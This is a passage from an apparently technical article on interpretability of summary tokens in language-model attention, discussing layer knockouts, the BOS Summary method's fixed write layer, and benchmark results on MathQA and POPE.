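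The opposite knockout, which would block the summaries and leave the full-attention layers open, would show whether the hybrid needs both routes. The evidence on where the hybrid reads the summaries comes from attention weights. In the V2 design, some layers merge groups of 128 summaries into single entries. In the layers the team displayed for one prompt, these entries received 8 to 14% of the attention in the shallow layers and 73 to 88% in the middle and deep ones. If the weights are a good guide, a knockout should show that the model reads the summaries in its upper layers.

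Nobody appears to have published a layer-by-layer knockout of the summaries in SepLLM or Kwai Summary Attention. Each experiment above changes all layers, or all layers of one type, at once.

### A write layer chosen in advance

*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) fixes the layer as well as the token. BOS stands for "beginning of sequence", a marker that many models place before the text. This token can attend only to itself, so its vector contains nothing about the prompt, although it is often an attention sink.

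The method opens the mask for this one token in a single layer $\ell^*$ while the model processes the prompt:

$$M_{0j} = 0 \quad \text{for every position } j, \text{ in layer } \ell^* \text{ only}$$

Position 0 is the BOS token. It collects content from the whole prompt in layer $\ell^*$, and later positions can read this content from the next layer onward. All other tokens keep the ordinary causal mask.

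This gives exact answers to check a method against. Blocking attention from the BOS token to the prompt should have an effect only in layer $\ell^*$. Exchanging the BOS token's vector between two prompts can have an effect only after $\ell^*$. Saliency flow for these write edges must be zero in every layer except $\ell^*$.

The size of the effect is also known in advance. Blocking the write restores the ordinary model, so the comparison with ordinary step-by-step prompting is already a knockout. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, Gemma-3-12B answered 77.3% correctly with the summary and 70.1% without it. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.0% with the summary and 84.9% without it, which leaves almost nothing for any method to detect. The direct routes stay open in both cases, so the summary can only add to what the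 model already has.

Zhu and colleagues tried every layer as $\ell^*$ and found that accuracy was nearly constant over much of the model's depth. This makes the design convenient for calibration, since an experimenter could place the write in layer 5, then 15, then 25, and check whether the estimated write layer moves with it. These accuracy results do not show where an unmodified model would form a summary.

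They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with the summary and then tested the same weights with the mask closed again. This is a write knockout in a model that had the chance to learn to use the summary. But the experimenters chose the layer, so the test doesn't show whether a search would find it. A search of this kind, with $\ell^*$ hidden from the person running it, doesn't appear to have been published either.

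The BOS token would be a hard test of whether these methods can separate storage from steering. With the summary, the right prompt out of 500 could be decoded from the token's vector in up to 68% of cases in Qwen2.5-VL and 97% in Qwen3-VL (chance is 0.2%). But the summary also made later tokens attend less to the BOS token and more to the prompt. Attention to the BOS token fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL and only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B, yet Llama gained more accuracy over the best competing method (3.6 points against 1.4). Zhu and colleagues say their measurements don't separate the two explanations.

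Two runs could test whether the gain comes from the summary stored in the BOS token. One would give each prompt the BOS vector from a different prompt. If accuracy stayed as high, the gain wouldn't depend on the summary's content. The other would keep each prompt's own BOS vector but freeze all later attention at the ordinary model's weights, so any remaining gain would have to come from what the BOS token stores.
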